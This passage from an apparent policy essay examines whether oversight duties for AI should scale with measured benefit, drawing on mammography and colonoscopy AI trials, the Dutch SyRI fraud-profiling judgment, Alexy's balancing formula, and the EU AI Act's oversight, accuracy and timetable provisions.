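| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

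Screening with AI found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. Most of the additional cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Screening with AI did not find more low-grade in situ growths, the kind most likely to be harmless.

The interval-cancer result is weaker. The trial was designed to rule out a rate more than 20% higher with AI support than under standard reading. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This ruled out an increase of more than 20% but did not prove that AI support reduces interval cancers.

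The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 versus 93, calculated from the published rates). Its total was 420, compared with 355 in the group without AI, although random assignment should have produced groups with similar numbers of cancers. Standard reading would probably have found many of the additional cancers at the next screening. Others may be cancers that would never have caused harm, in which case finding them was overdiagnosis. Sensitivity can't distinguish the two, because every cancer found counts as a success. The next screening round should help distinguish them, since earlier detection should leave fewer cancers to find.

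In the proposal's terms, the gain over existing practice is practically zero if every false positive and every interval cancer counts as one error, because the error rate was 16.1 per 1,000 women with AI and 16.2 without. But readings fell from 2.07 to 1.15 per woman, so if the AI program is cheap enough, the cost in the net gain formula is negative and subtracting it leaves a clear net gain. The gross gain would also be larger for a screening programme that counts a missed cancer as much worse than a false alarm. A regulator could call the same result negligible or substantial, depending on how it defines an error.

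### What the trial leaves open

MASAI, the best trial in the field, had no group in which the program decided alone, so its gross gain, as Ferrario, Facchini and Durán define the term, is unknown.

The trial also tested the risk scores, the marks and the change in the number of readers as a package, so its results cannot show which of these led to the additional cancers being found. Hernström and colleagues cite two other prospective studies, from Sweden and Hungary, that added AI to the reading process differently and found increases in detection of only 4–5%. The way a programme uses AI may therefore matter a lot, though different software may also explain the gap.

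All four sites were in southwest Sweden, where radiologists recall few women by international standards. The sites used one version of one program with one make of mammography machine, and most of the 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 examinations a year. The trial did not record race or ethnicity. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, cites some support from two non-randomised studies elsewhere, in which detection rose by 17% and 18%.

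Even within the trial, the gain from AI grew over time, with detection about 20% higher at an interim analysis of 80,033 women and 29% higher by the end. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists got better at using the program or came to trust it more, but the change may also have been chance.

### Whether small polyps matter

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and removes polyps, which are small growths. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection software analyzes the video and highlights possible polyps, and the doctor decides whether to remove them. Trials usually report the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

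Doctors find adenomas in more colonoscopies when they use computer-assisted detection software. *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE), relies on a review of 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients. Doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with the software and 36.7% without it. They found advanced growths, which are the most likely to become cancer, in 12.7% with the software and 11.5% without it. They also found more polyps with no potential to become cancer, in 34.0% of colonoscopies with the software and 28.8% without it.

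The average covers products of varying quality. Downes, Dadswell and colleagues (2026) analysed each product separately in *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy* and estimated relative increases in adenoma detection ranging from 2% to 36%. The increase was not statistically significant for two products. In every trial the doctors knew when the software was on, which may have affected how carefully they looked.

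It is much less clear that patients benefit. The argument that they do starts from comparisons between doctors, which found that patients of doctors with high detection rates get fewer bowel cancers later. A doctor who finds many small adenomas is probably thorough in general, and so also finds more of the large or flat growths that matter most. Software that mainly helps doctors find small adenomas may raise their detection rates without making them more thorough in other ways.

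*Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomised trial from April 2026, tested computer-assisted colonoscopy in centres that already detected many adenomas. The software did not significantly raise the adenoma detection rate, but it increased the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy. Most of the additional adenomas were tiny, and detection of advanced adenomas was about the same. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer Through AI-Enhanced Liquid Biopsy*, a review published in September 2026, found no randomised trial that had shown fewer bowel cancers or deaths.

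Without such trials, guideline panels have used a simulation. For every 10,000 people followed for ten years, it predicts 71 bowel cancers and 13 deaths with the software, compared with 82 cancers and 15 deaths without it. It also predicts that 635 more people would need follow-up colonoscopies, or about 58 for each cancer avoided. However, the simulation can't settle the dispute because it assumes what one side claims, that a higher detection rate prevents cancer to the extent seen in comparisons between doctors.

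The simulation predicts that cancers diagnosed after a colonoscopy would fall from 34 to 23 per 10,000. A trial testing this directly would need about 37,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, by the standard formula for comparing two rates, and it would have to follow them for years. ACCEPT, a large international trial of AI in colonoscopy, might eventually provide an answer.

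### Three panels and three answers

Three guideline panels reached different conclusions from this evidence. Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) suggest not using the software routinely in their BMJ guideline, *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy*. The ESGE panel voted 13 to 6 to recommend the software. The American Gastroenterological Association makes no recommendation in *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy*.

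The panels reached different conclusions from shared evidence. The ESGE panel used the BMJ panel's evidence, and The Hospitalist (2025) reports that the AGA and the BMJ collaborated on the evidence review. Both panels that took a position called their recommendation weak. The BMJ panel gave more weight to the additional colonoscopies and anxiety that many patients would experience, while the ESGE majority gave more weight to the chance of avoiding cancer. The two panels also considered slightly different questions, since the ESGE excluded patients who have a colonoscopy because of symptoms.

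To apply a rule that ties duties to the size of a gain, someone has to judge how large the gain is. If these panels had been regulators applying the rule, they would probably have used the same numbers to set different duties from one another.

### What happens when the software is off

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) raised the possibility that doctors who get used to the software do worse without it. The Polish study used data from four centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then had it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies in the three months or so before the introduction with unassisted ones in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change, while doctors were getting used to the software.

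The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had practised for an average of nearly 28 years, so it seems unlikely that they forgot how to recognise an adenoma within three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to such help become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change, so the missing adenomas may have been mostly the small ones whose importance is disputed.

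But the comparison was not randomised, and more than the software changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were also slightly younger, and doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age, but only by dividing patients into those two groups. They had no record of how long doctors spent looking or, in more than a third of cases, of the reason for the colonoscopy. However, more of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, which should have pushed the detection rate up. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warns against concluding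 that AI alone caused the fall.

Budzyń and colleagues report that doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the AI software was introduced. Afterwards, over the same months, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with the software and 22.4% without it. The researchers think that exposure to AI lowered unassisted performance, which may also have inflated the benefit measured in randomised trials. But detection would also have fallen both with and without the software if the later patients had fewer adenomas or if busier doctors looked less carefully.

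The closest thing to a replication is *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian study of 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before they had the software, while they used it and after they lost it. The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For experienced doctors, this rate was 28.3% before they had the software and 27.2% after they lost it, a difference well within chance. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, but after they lost it, their rate did not differ significantly from the starting rate.

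This is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. The Polish doctors were switching between assisted and unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software, so a temporary loss of attention could have shown up in the Polish study but not the Norwegian one. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is imprecise, and its confidence interval allows for a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish fall. Pedersen and colleagues discuss a study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection held up over three years, but doctors may have improved for other reasons in that time. No one has yet repeated the Polish comparison with random assignment.

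### Counting the patients behind a result

The fragility index is one attempt to measure how secure a result is. It applies when a study compares two groups on a yes-or-no outcome and finds a statistically significant difference. An analyst changes one patient at a time from "no event" to "event" in the group with fewer events, recalculating the p-value after each change. The index is the number of changes needed for the p-value to reach 0.05.

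In MASAI, radiologists found 262 cancers with standard reading and 338 with AI support. If standard reading had found 25 more, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value just under 0.05. With 26 more, the p-value would be about 0.054, so the fragility index for cancer detection is 26.

The trial's main result is much less secure. With 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82, the upper end of the confidence interval would have risen from 18% to about 21%, and the trial would not have ruled out a 20% increase. The Polish result has an index of 10 by the chi-squared test that Budzyń and colleagues used.

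These figures are easy to understand, but they can mislead:

- **The index mostly reflects the p-value and the size of the study.** At MASAI's interim analysis, the p-value for cancer detection was 0.052, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026. There was no significant result to overturn. The index reached 26 after another 26,000 women had joined, with the same program at the same sites.
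- **It has no natural scale.** An index of 26 looks more secure than one of 10. But 26 is 0.05% of the women in MASAI's standard group, and 10 is 1.5% of the later Polish patients, so dividing by group size reverses the order.
- **It ignores how likely the changes are.** Twenty-six more cancers would be 10% more than the radiologists found with standard reading, which is hardly a clerical slip.
- **It doesn't detect bias.** The main doubt about the Polish study is whether the two groups of patients were comparable, and a higher index would not resolve it.

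The index also depends on the arbitrary cut-off of 0.05. A further problem for regulators is that the index covers only statistical uncertainty, so a result with a very high index may still disappear after a software update or in a different hospital.

### Present duties and those the proposal would add

Regulators do not currently base the duties on AI in breast screening or colonoscopy mainly on the size of its benefit. Most of the polyp programs listed in NICE's *Information about the technologies* belong to class IIa, the lower of the two middle classes in EU law on medical devices. A device's class depends on its purpose and the harm it could do. An outside body must assess a class IIa product before it goes on sale, and the manufacturer must then monitor it and report serious incidents. Transpara also has EU certification and approval from the US Food and Drug Administration, according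 to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Some screening programmes in Sweden and Denmark already use AI to read mammograms, mainly because they are short of radiologists, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*.

England comes closer to the proposal when it decides what its health service should pay for. NICE, the institute that advises the service, judges polyp software by the evidence for each product. Healthcare Management's *NICE conditionally recommends AI tools that spot warning signs of bowel cancer* names five detection programs that hospitals can use while more evidence is collected over four years. In its draft guidance, NICE wanted that evidence to include cancers diagnosed after a colonoscopy, and it limited five other programs to research. Medtronic told NICE in the consultation that GI Genius,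 which it sells and which is one of the five conditionally recommended programs, deserved a full recommendation.

The proposal gives no clear answer for breast screening without an error rate for the AI alone. If a regulator used double reading as the comparator instead, it could reasonably treat the gain as stable within programmes like the Swedish one. It would then impose fairly light duties to track interval cancers and recheck performance when the software, machines or population changed. A programme in a country with much higher recall rates would need its own trial period first. Requiring a second radiologist for every mammogram would be a poor precaution, because it would add about 49,000 readings in a group the size of MASAI's and eliminate the labour saving.

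Polyp software gives a large gain in adenomas found, which many trials have confirmed, but its gain in cancers prevented is small and very uncertain. Cancers prevented is the better measure because it is what patients care about, and a regulator using it would impose heavier duties on the software. That measure supports a narrower scope of use, and Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving priority to trainees and doctors early in their careers. Requiring more human review would make little sense because a doctor already makes every decision.

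A more useful duty would be to switch the software off on randomly chosen days, as the Polish centres did for their trial. Hospitals would then have a continuing measure of how well their doctors do alone and how much the software adds. They should also keep the detection rates from before they introduced the software, because comparing days with and without it can't reveal a decline that affects both. But if Budzyń and colleagues are right, patients who come in on days without the software would get worse colonoscopies than they would have before the hospital started using it.

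## The Dutch SyRI judgment and the weight of an unproven benefit

Dozens of trials have measured what polyp-detection software finds. The Dutch government had much less evidence that SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication") worked. SyRI linked public records to flag people and addresses for possible welfare or tax fraud, until the District Court of The Hague ended its use on privacy grounds in February 2020. The judges refused to require proof that SyRI worked, even though the case looks like one in which a right outweighed an unproven benefit.

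### How SyRI selected people

According to the Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), a project began when several public bodies, such as a municipality, the tax authority and a benefits agency, asked the Minister of Social Affairs to run SyRI. In practice, projects targeted neighbourhoods known as problem areas. The Gemeente Rotterdam's public notice *Inzet SyRI in Bloemhof en Hillesluis* (2018) announced that data on every household in two neighbourhoods would go into SyRI. The rules allowed 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, property, housing, benefits, debts, pensions and past fines, and the court found it hard to think of any personal data that they excluded.

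A foundation that handles data for municipalities merged the files, replaced names and addresses with codes, and ran the risk model. The model added up points for each indicator of possible fraud, more for rarer ones, and flagged cases whose total reached a set cut-off. Analysts at the labour inspectorate then received the real identities, looked for false alarms and issued a "risk report" on anyone they thought worth investigating. The public bodies decided what to do with each report. A report could not justify a penalty by itself, but it could stay on a register for two years without anyone having to tell the person concerned, and the police and prosecutors could ask to see it.

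The State called the model a simple decision tree, and the court accepted that it did not use deep learning at the time, although the law allowed it. Much as in the dermatologist's clinic, a program picked out cases, and people checked them and made the decisions. But the State did not show the court how it had validated the model, so there were no error rates from which to calculate any gain.

### What the projects found

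Public bodies had used the same technique for years before SyRI got its own legal basis. The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2015), a minister's letter to the lower house of the Dutch parliament, lists the results of 21 such projects between 2008 and 2014. They produced about €12.3 million in tax assessments and fines, €3.4 million in corrected allowances, €4.8 million from benefit fraud and €1.5 million from breaches of labour law. The total was about €22 million, or roughly €1 million per project, although the project in Almelo had no financial result.

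It is impossible to tell how much of this money the data linkage brought in. Only 22 of the partnership's 160 projects in those years used SyRI or its forerunners. The others would have been an obvious comparison, but the letter includes neither their results nor the cost of any of the investigations.

The evidence from the later projects is worse. In Capelle aan den IJssel, SyRI generated 137 risk reports, which led to 41 addresses. State Secretary Van Ark told parliament that the reports played no part in the investigations there because some data fields were filled in wrongly (Tweede Kamer, 2019). A draft of the project's final report gave a different explanation, that most of the information was already known or out of date. Van Ark later admitted that the government's replies had been confusing (Tweede Kamer, 2020). Officials could not trace why the final version left out the draft's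 statement that SyRI had led to no investigations.

Privacy-Web mistakenly repeats a claim that 62 of 113 high-risk reports in Capelle were false positives. The agencies had chosen those 113 addresses without SyRI, according to Van Ark's earlier answer, published by the Tweede Kamer (2018). The figure is more useful as a baseline. If investigators found violations at the other 51 addresses, the agencies' own method had a success rate of 45%, which SyRI would have had to beat. SyRI has no success rate to compare, because nobody investigated the addresses it flagged.

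By the time of that answer, officials had destroyed the project's data, as the law required, and could no longer reconstruct the procedure. Deletion protects the people in the files but also removes the evidence about the system. Officials could have avoided most of this problem by keeping anonymous counts of reports, investigations and violations.

### What the judges accepted and what they could not check

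The claimants, mainly civil rights groups, relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The article protects private life but permits interference that is lawful and necessary in a democratic society for certain purposes, including a country's economic wellbeing. The court readily accepted that fighting fraud was such a purpose. The State put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between €500 million and €1 billion, and the claimants did not dispute these figures.

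The claimants argued that SyRI was ineffective because its projects had produced no results. The court rejected the argument. It found no rule in the case law of the European Court of Human Rights requiring a State to prove a system's actual effectiveness beforehand to show a pressing social need. SyRI therefore met the general requirement of necessity and failed only when the court weighed the details of the legislation against the intrusion.

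The main difficulty was that the State kept the model and its indicators secret to stop people from adapting their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges could not tell how officials had built the decision tree or checked the indicators. They also could not tell whether the model treated low income or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud, a risk they took seriously. The analysts' search for false alarms did not reassure the judges, because the analysts' method of making the final selection was also secret.

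Other safeguards were too weak to make up for this:

- **Notice.** People did not learn that SyRI had processed their data or that a risk report existed, so they could hardly defend themselves against it.
- **Independent review.** Each public body judged for itself whether its own data were necessary. No outsider looked at the combined data before a project began, and the steering group that advised the minister consisted of bodies with an interest in catching fraud.
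- **Privacy assessment.** The State had assessed the risks to privacy once, for the legislation as a whole, and did not explain why it had not done so for each of the five projects.

The court declared the provisions on SyRI to have no binding effect. It did not condemn risk profiles in general, and it refused to order the State to disclose the model. It also left open the possibility that further legal safeguards might compensate for a lack of insight into a model. This is fairly close to the proposal of Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, except that the extra safeguards would be justified by secrecy, regardless of the size of the benefit.

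The government's response gave more weight to effectiveness. In a letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2020), the government explained that the instrument also had to be efficient, effective and useful to the bodies that wanted it. SyRI had not proved itself on these points, which was part of the reason the government did not appeal. Human Rights Watch (2020) sees the ruling as vindicating those who want due diligence to be central to the design of such systems. A commentary published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, is more cautious and finds that little can be concluded from the judgment about fraud detection in general. Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* describes how SyRI-style profiling later resurfaced in the Netherlands.

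The court wanted to see why certain facts justify suspicion, but it did not require governments to prove a benefit before using an algorithm. One example of such facts, from the legislative history, was a person renting several lock-up garages and registering several vehicles in a short time. The government could have answered part of the court's objection with evidence that such people commit more fraud than others, but not by showing that it had recovered more money.

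### Alexy's discount for uncertain benefits

The Hague judges had no explicit method for weighing a doubtful benefit, but legal theory offers one. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, treats each side of a balance as the product of three judgments:

weight = intensity of the effect × abstract weight × reliability of the factual premises

The intensity is how severely the measure interferes with the right or, for the benefit, how much the public would lose without the measure. The abstract weight is a principle's importance apart from the case at hand; life, for example, ranks above general freedom of action. If the two principles have equal abstract weights, these cancel out. The result is the weight of the right divided by the weight of the benefit. The right prevails if the result is above 1, and the benefit prevails if it is below 1.

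Alexy usually grades intensity as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). Reliable premises count fully, plausible ones count half, and those that are merely not evidently false count a quarter. If the interference is certain and the abstract weights are equal, a serious benefit compares with the interference as follows:

| Premises behind the benefit | Weight of the benefit | Light interference (1) | Moderate interference (2) | Serious interference (4) |
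|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 4 | Benefit prevails | Benefit prevails | Tie |
| Plausible | 2 | Benefit prevails | Tie | Right prevails |
| Not evidently false | 1 | Tie | Right prevails | Right prevails |

A tie leaves the decision to the legislature. Alexy also uses the formula to infer what a court must have assumed. The German Federal Constitutional Court upheld a ban on cannabis although it considered the evidence for the ban only "maintainable", which Alexy equates with plausible. The benefit could therefore weigh at most 4 × ½ = 2, so the court must have regarded the interference with personal liberty as no more than moderate.

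The Dutch court gave no grades, but the table shows where the disagreement about SyRI would lie. If fighting fraud is a serious benefit and the €22 million makes SyRI's contribution plausible, a moderate intrusion results in a tie and a serious one outweighs the benefit. After Capelle, it may be fairer to call SyRI's contribution "not evidently false", in which case even a moderate intrusion outweighs the benefit.

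The definition of the benefit also means that only the fraud SyRI would catch and other methods would miss counts in its favour. That is far less than the total fraud the State cited.

Alexy's reliability factor discounts fragile benefits, which the net gain formula does not do. It can also help show which extra duties are worth imposing. A government that claims a serious but merely plausible benefit could avoid losing by reducing the intrusion from serious to moderate, for instance by using less data, informing people and submitting to independent review. Duties that neither reduce the intrusion nor improve the evidence would not help.

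But a small benefit and an uncertain one can have the same weight. A light benefit that is certain weighs 1, and so does a serious benefit whose premises are not evidently false. More testing might raise the second weight to 4, but it can't raise the first, because that benefit is already certain.

A worse problem is that the discount applies to harms as well as benefits. The claimants could not show that SyRI discriminated, because the State would not reveal the model. If discrimination counts as a serious harm but only a plausible one, its weight falls from 4 to 2, and the State gains from its own secrecy. The Hague judges instead held the uncertainty against the State. A regulator who adopts Alexy's discount therefore also needs a rule about who must produce the evidence.

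### Whether the numbers feign precision

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues that there are no rational standards for weighing rights, so judges do it arbitrarily or out of habit. The legal scholar Bernhard Schlink similarly thinks that balancing ends in subjective evaluations. Multiplying these evaluations may only make them look more exact. *Una vez más* notes a consensus about the content of Alexy's laws of balancing but finds their mathematical expression highly open to criticism.

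The results depend on the numbers chosen. If plausible premises counted 0.8 instead of 0.5, a serious benefit would weigh 3.2 and outweigh a moderate intrusion instead of tying with it. Nothing in the SyRI case, or in constitutional law generally, makes 0.5 the correct discount.

Alexy replies that the numbers only illustrate the structure of an argument. The real premises are judgments about intensity, importance and reliability, which a court has to justify with reasons that others can criticise. He agrees that nobody can measure these qualities on a continuous scale. Three grades are often hard enough to apply, and he thinks nine are about as many as people can understand. He still considers the judgments comparable, because everyone in the dispute is arguing about what matters under the same constitution.

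This is a good defence of the formula as a checklist. A judge who uses it has to say how reliable the government's evidence is, which courts often leave vague. But the formula is little help to a regulator who wants a cut-off for "small or fragile" gains, since the cut-off would depend on numbers that Alexy chose for illustration.

### Benefits that depend on an inference

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, place the burden of proof on the institution that uses the system. They argue that a benefit that depends on an inference about a person should count only to the extent that the institution has substantiated the inference. In one example, an employer's model accurately predicts which employees will stay for a year. Managers take an applicant's low score as a sign of poor diligence and reject the applicant.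 The model's accuracy supports the forecast but not the judgment about character, because people also leave jobs because of bad working conditions or better offers. That accuracy also does not show that rejecting people with low scores improves recruitment.

Evidence for an inference has to pass three tests. Construct validity means the output measures what the institution claims it measures. Internal validity means the evidence supports the claimed relationship in the setting studied, after examining other explanations. External validity means the result also applies to the people and circumstances for which the institution will use it.

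SyRI would have had trouble with all three. Owning several garages and cars may indicate undeclared income, but it may also reflect a hobby. Officials improved the model using feedback on its risk reports, and that feedback contains no information about fraud among people the model never flagged. A model checked in a few problem districts also may not work elsewhere. Investigating a random sample of unflagged households would help with the second problem, but it would mean inspecting people who aren't suspected of anything.

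A benefit still counts if someone has demonstrated it without relying on the inference. The Swedish mammography trial measured cancers directly, so its result is good evidence for that way of screening even if nobody can explain what the risk score means. The money from the early Dutch projects could also count if there were a proper comparison.

Mukundan and colleagues find a basis for their rule in *Puttaswamy*, the 2017 judgment in which nine judges of India's Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right. Under that judgment, the State may interfere with privacy only by law, for a legitimate aim and in proportion to it. One of the judges, Chandrachud, also observed that institutions can combine pieces of information into new knowledge that people never disclosed. Mukundan and colleagues reason that privacy protection should therefore cover claims derived from people's information,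 and that a legitimate aim cannot make up for missing evidence. Both this reasoning and their proposal to apply it to private companies extend the judgment, so courts may or may not accept them.

They turn the rule into a procedure called a Validity Case. The institution states the exact claim behind a decision, what supports it, what could undermine it and why the evidence applies to the people concerned. It also states how far anyone may rely on the claim, who answers a challenge and what would trigger a new assessment. An assessor can reach four findings:

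| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reformulate or withdraw it |
| The claim is meaningful but the evidence is insufficient | Get better evidence, narrow the use or withhold reliance |
| The evidence supports a limited use | Permit only that use, with monitoring and enforceable restrictions |
| The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails | Suspend the affected use and reconsider past decisions |

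This solves two problems with the proposal to scale oversight to gains. It includes the option to refuse a use, and it demands better evidence only where evidence is lacking. A forensic laboratory with a well-validated method would not face extra duties merely because its gain is small. Scrutiny would rise with the severity of the consequences and the difficulty of the evidence.

The procedure has no general threshold for sufficient evidence, so different assessors could reach different findings, as the three colonoscopy panels did. Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether assessors would apply the procedure consistently or whether it would improve decisions.

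### Whether accuracy can justify an intrusion at all

A critic could reject this whole approach. If privacy and equal treatment are rights, a government should not be able to justify infringing them by building a more accurate model, and a formula that multiplies rights by fractions seems to encourage governments to try.

Under Article 8, at least, a court has to make the comparison. The article permits some interference with private life, and a court cannot judge whether an interference is necessary without asking what it achieves. Ignoring accuracy would also hurt the people whose records are analysed, because anyone wrongly flagged for fraud has a strong interest in the court asking how often this happens.

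The critic has a stronger argument about particular protections. Most of the court's objections would still apply even if SyRI had been right about every person it flagged. Those people would still not have known about the reports, and no independent body would have checked whether the State needed so much of their data. Accuracy does not rule out discrimination either, because a model may predict correctly from a disadvantage that society should not hold against anyone. Mukundan and colleagues therefore insist that a system with strong validation must still meet independent legal constraints.

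Alexy thinks that balancing can itself produce firm limits. One of his examples is a German case in which a satirical magazine called a paraplegic officer a "cripple". He considers this an attack on the man's dignity that hardly any reason could justify. The values on his nine-grade scale double at each step, so the most serious interference weighs 256 times as much as the most trivial reason for it. But such limits protect people only if the judge grades the interference correctly, which will not satisfy someone who wants a limit that judges cannot override by balancing.

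A rule that ties regulation to gains can meet much of this objection by keeping some duties fixed. However well a program performs, the organization using it should have to tell people about decisions that affect them, give them a way to challenge those decisions and comply with discrimination law. A large and stable gain could still justify fewer audits, a wider scope of use or less frequent retesting.

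## The EU AI Act and oversight scaled to risk

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, regulates AI systems "according to the risks they pose", in the words of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Risk means the probability of harm combined with its severity. The law bans a few uses, imposes heavy duties on systems it classes as high-risk, and leaves most others largely alone. It does not relax these rules for a system with a proven benefit.

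A system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. It may be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I. Polyp-detection software falls into this group. Or it may serve a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education or access to welfare benefits.

The European Commission does consider benefit when it decides whether to add a use to Annex III or remove one. The criteria in Article 7 include the magnitude and likelihood of the benefit. But the Commission applies this criterion to a whole category of systems, so a company that proves its own hiring tool works doesn't get lighter duties.

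### Tools that do not influence the decision

Suppose a company sells a program that reads job applications and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. A recruiter sees the scores, reads the applications and decides whom to interview. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, so the program is high-risk unless Article 6(3) exempts it.

That article exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must also meet one of four conditions:

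- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A program that only converts CVs to a common layout would meet the first condition. The scoring tool is high-risk because the exemption never covers profiling, which includes automated evaluation of how well someone is likely to perform at work. This applies even if the seller calls scoring a preparatory task on the grounds that a recruiter makes the decision.

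Sellers decide for themselves whether they qualify. They must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, shortened the registration form but kept both duties.

This exemption does not depend on the size of the benefit, and the proposal by Ferrario, Facchini and Durán would have the opposite effect. A program that does not influence a decision cannot make it more accurate, so its gain in accuracy is zero. If the smallest gains led to the strictest duties, the CV converter would be among the programs facing them. The proposal makes sense only for programs that influence decisions, so a test like the one in Article 6(3) would have to come first.

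### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires sellers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Springlex's *Article 14 Human oversight*, an unofficial copy of the provision, oversight is particularly meant for risks that remain after the seller has met the Act's other requirements. Oversight must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

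Under Article 26 of the Act, the organisation that uses a high-risk AI system, called its deployer, must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them (Springlex, *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*). Article 14 allows both kinds of oversight that *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) distinguishes: people "in the loop" take an active part in a system's operation, while supervisors "on the loop" step in only when necessary.

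The scoring tool has little autonomy as long as a recruiter reads every application. If the employer let it reject everyone who scored below 40, it would have more autonomy and would need stronger oversight. For example, someone might have to read a sample of the rejected applications every week.

The gain affects none of this directly. A more accurate tool is less likely to cause harm, so it may need lighter oversight. But the gain depends on how well recruiters did before, as well as on the tool's accuracy. If two employers buy the same tool and one of them had careless recruiters, that employer gains more, while the risk to applicants may be the same at both.

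The Act sets a specific oversight rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. According to the copy published by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose a program produces 100 false matches and each reviewer would confirm 20 of them. If the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, about 4 false matches would get past both, but as many as 20 could if the same strong resemblance fools both reviewers.

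The second check is required however accurate the program is. But EU or national lawmakers can waive it in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A wrong match in these fields can lead to arrest or deportation, so the waiver doesn't depend on how severe the harm could be.

### Accuracy and monitoring without a comparator

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout a system's life. Sellers must state the accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The consistency requirement resembles the proposal's concern with stable gains, but it covers the system's own performance rather than the gain from using it. The article sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't require a comparison with unaided people.

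The seller of the scoring tool could therefore declare an accuracy of 73% without knowing whether recruiters alone get 65% or 85% right. The seller would also have to decide what counts as right. Agreement with past recruiters is easy to measure, but a program judged this way gets credit for repeating their mistakes. Later job performance is more relevant, but the employer observes it only for the people it hired.

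Under Article 72, sellers must collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale, in proportion to the nature of the technology and its risks. The data could show that the scoring tool has become less accurate, perhaps because applicants now write their CVs with AI. But they would not show whether recruiters had become less skilled unless some recruiters periodically worked without the scores, as the Polish endoscopists did without their software.

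The 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The template could include a comparison with unaided decisions, but sellers would be free to ignore the template.

### When the duties begin

Press accounts disagree about the Act's timetable. In late August 2026, The Brussels Times' *EU to regulate AI hiring, human oversight mandatory from 2026* (2026) reported that employers had to meet the requirements for hiring tools from 2 August. But the amending regulation, by then in force for a month, had postponed that date by sixteen months.

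| Systems | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

These dates apply to the classification rules in Article 6, the requirements for systems in Articles 8 to 15, and the duties of sellers and deployers in Articles 16 to 27. The European Union postponed the dates because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the rules.

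Article 72 is in a different chapter, which the postponement does not mention, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it binds only sellers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply yet, so it probably has no practical effect until they do.

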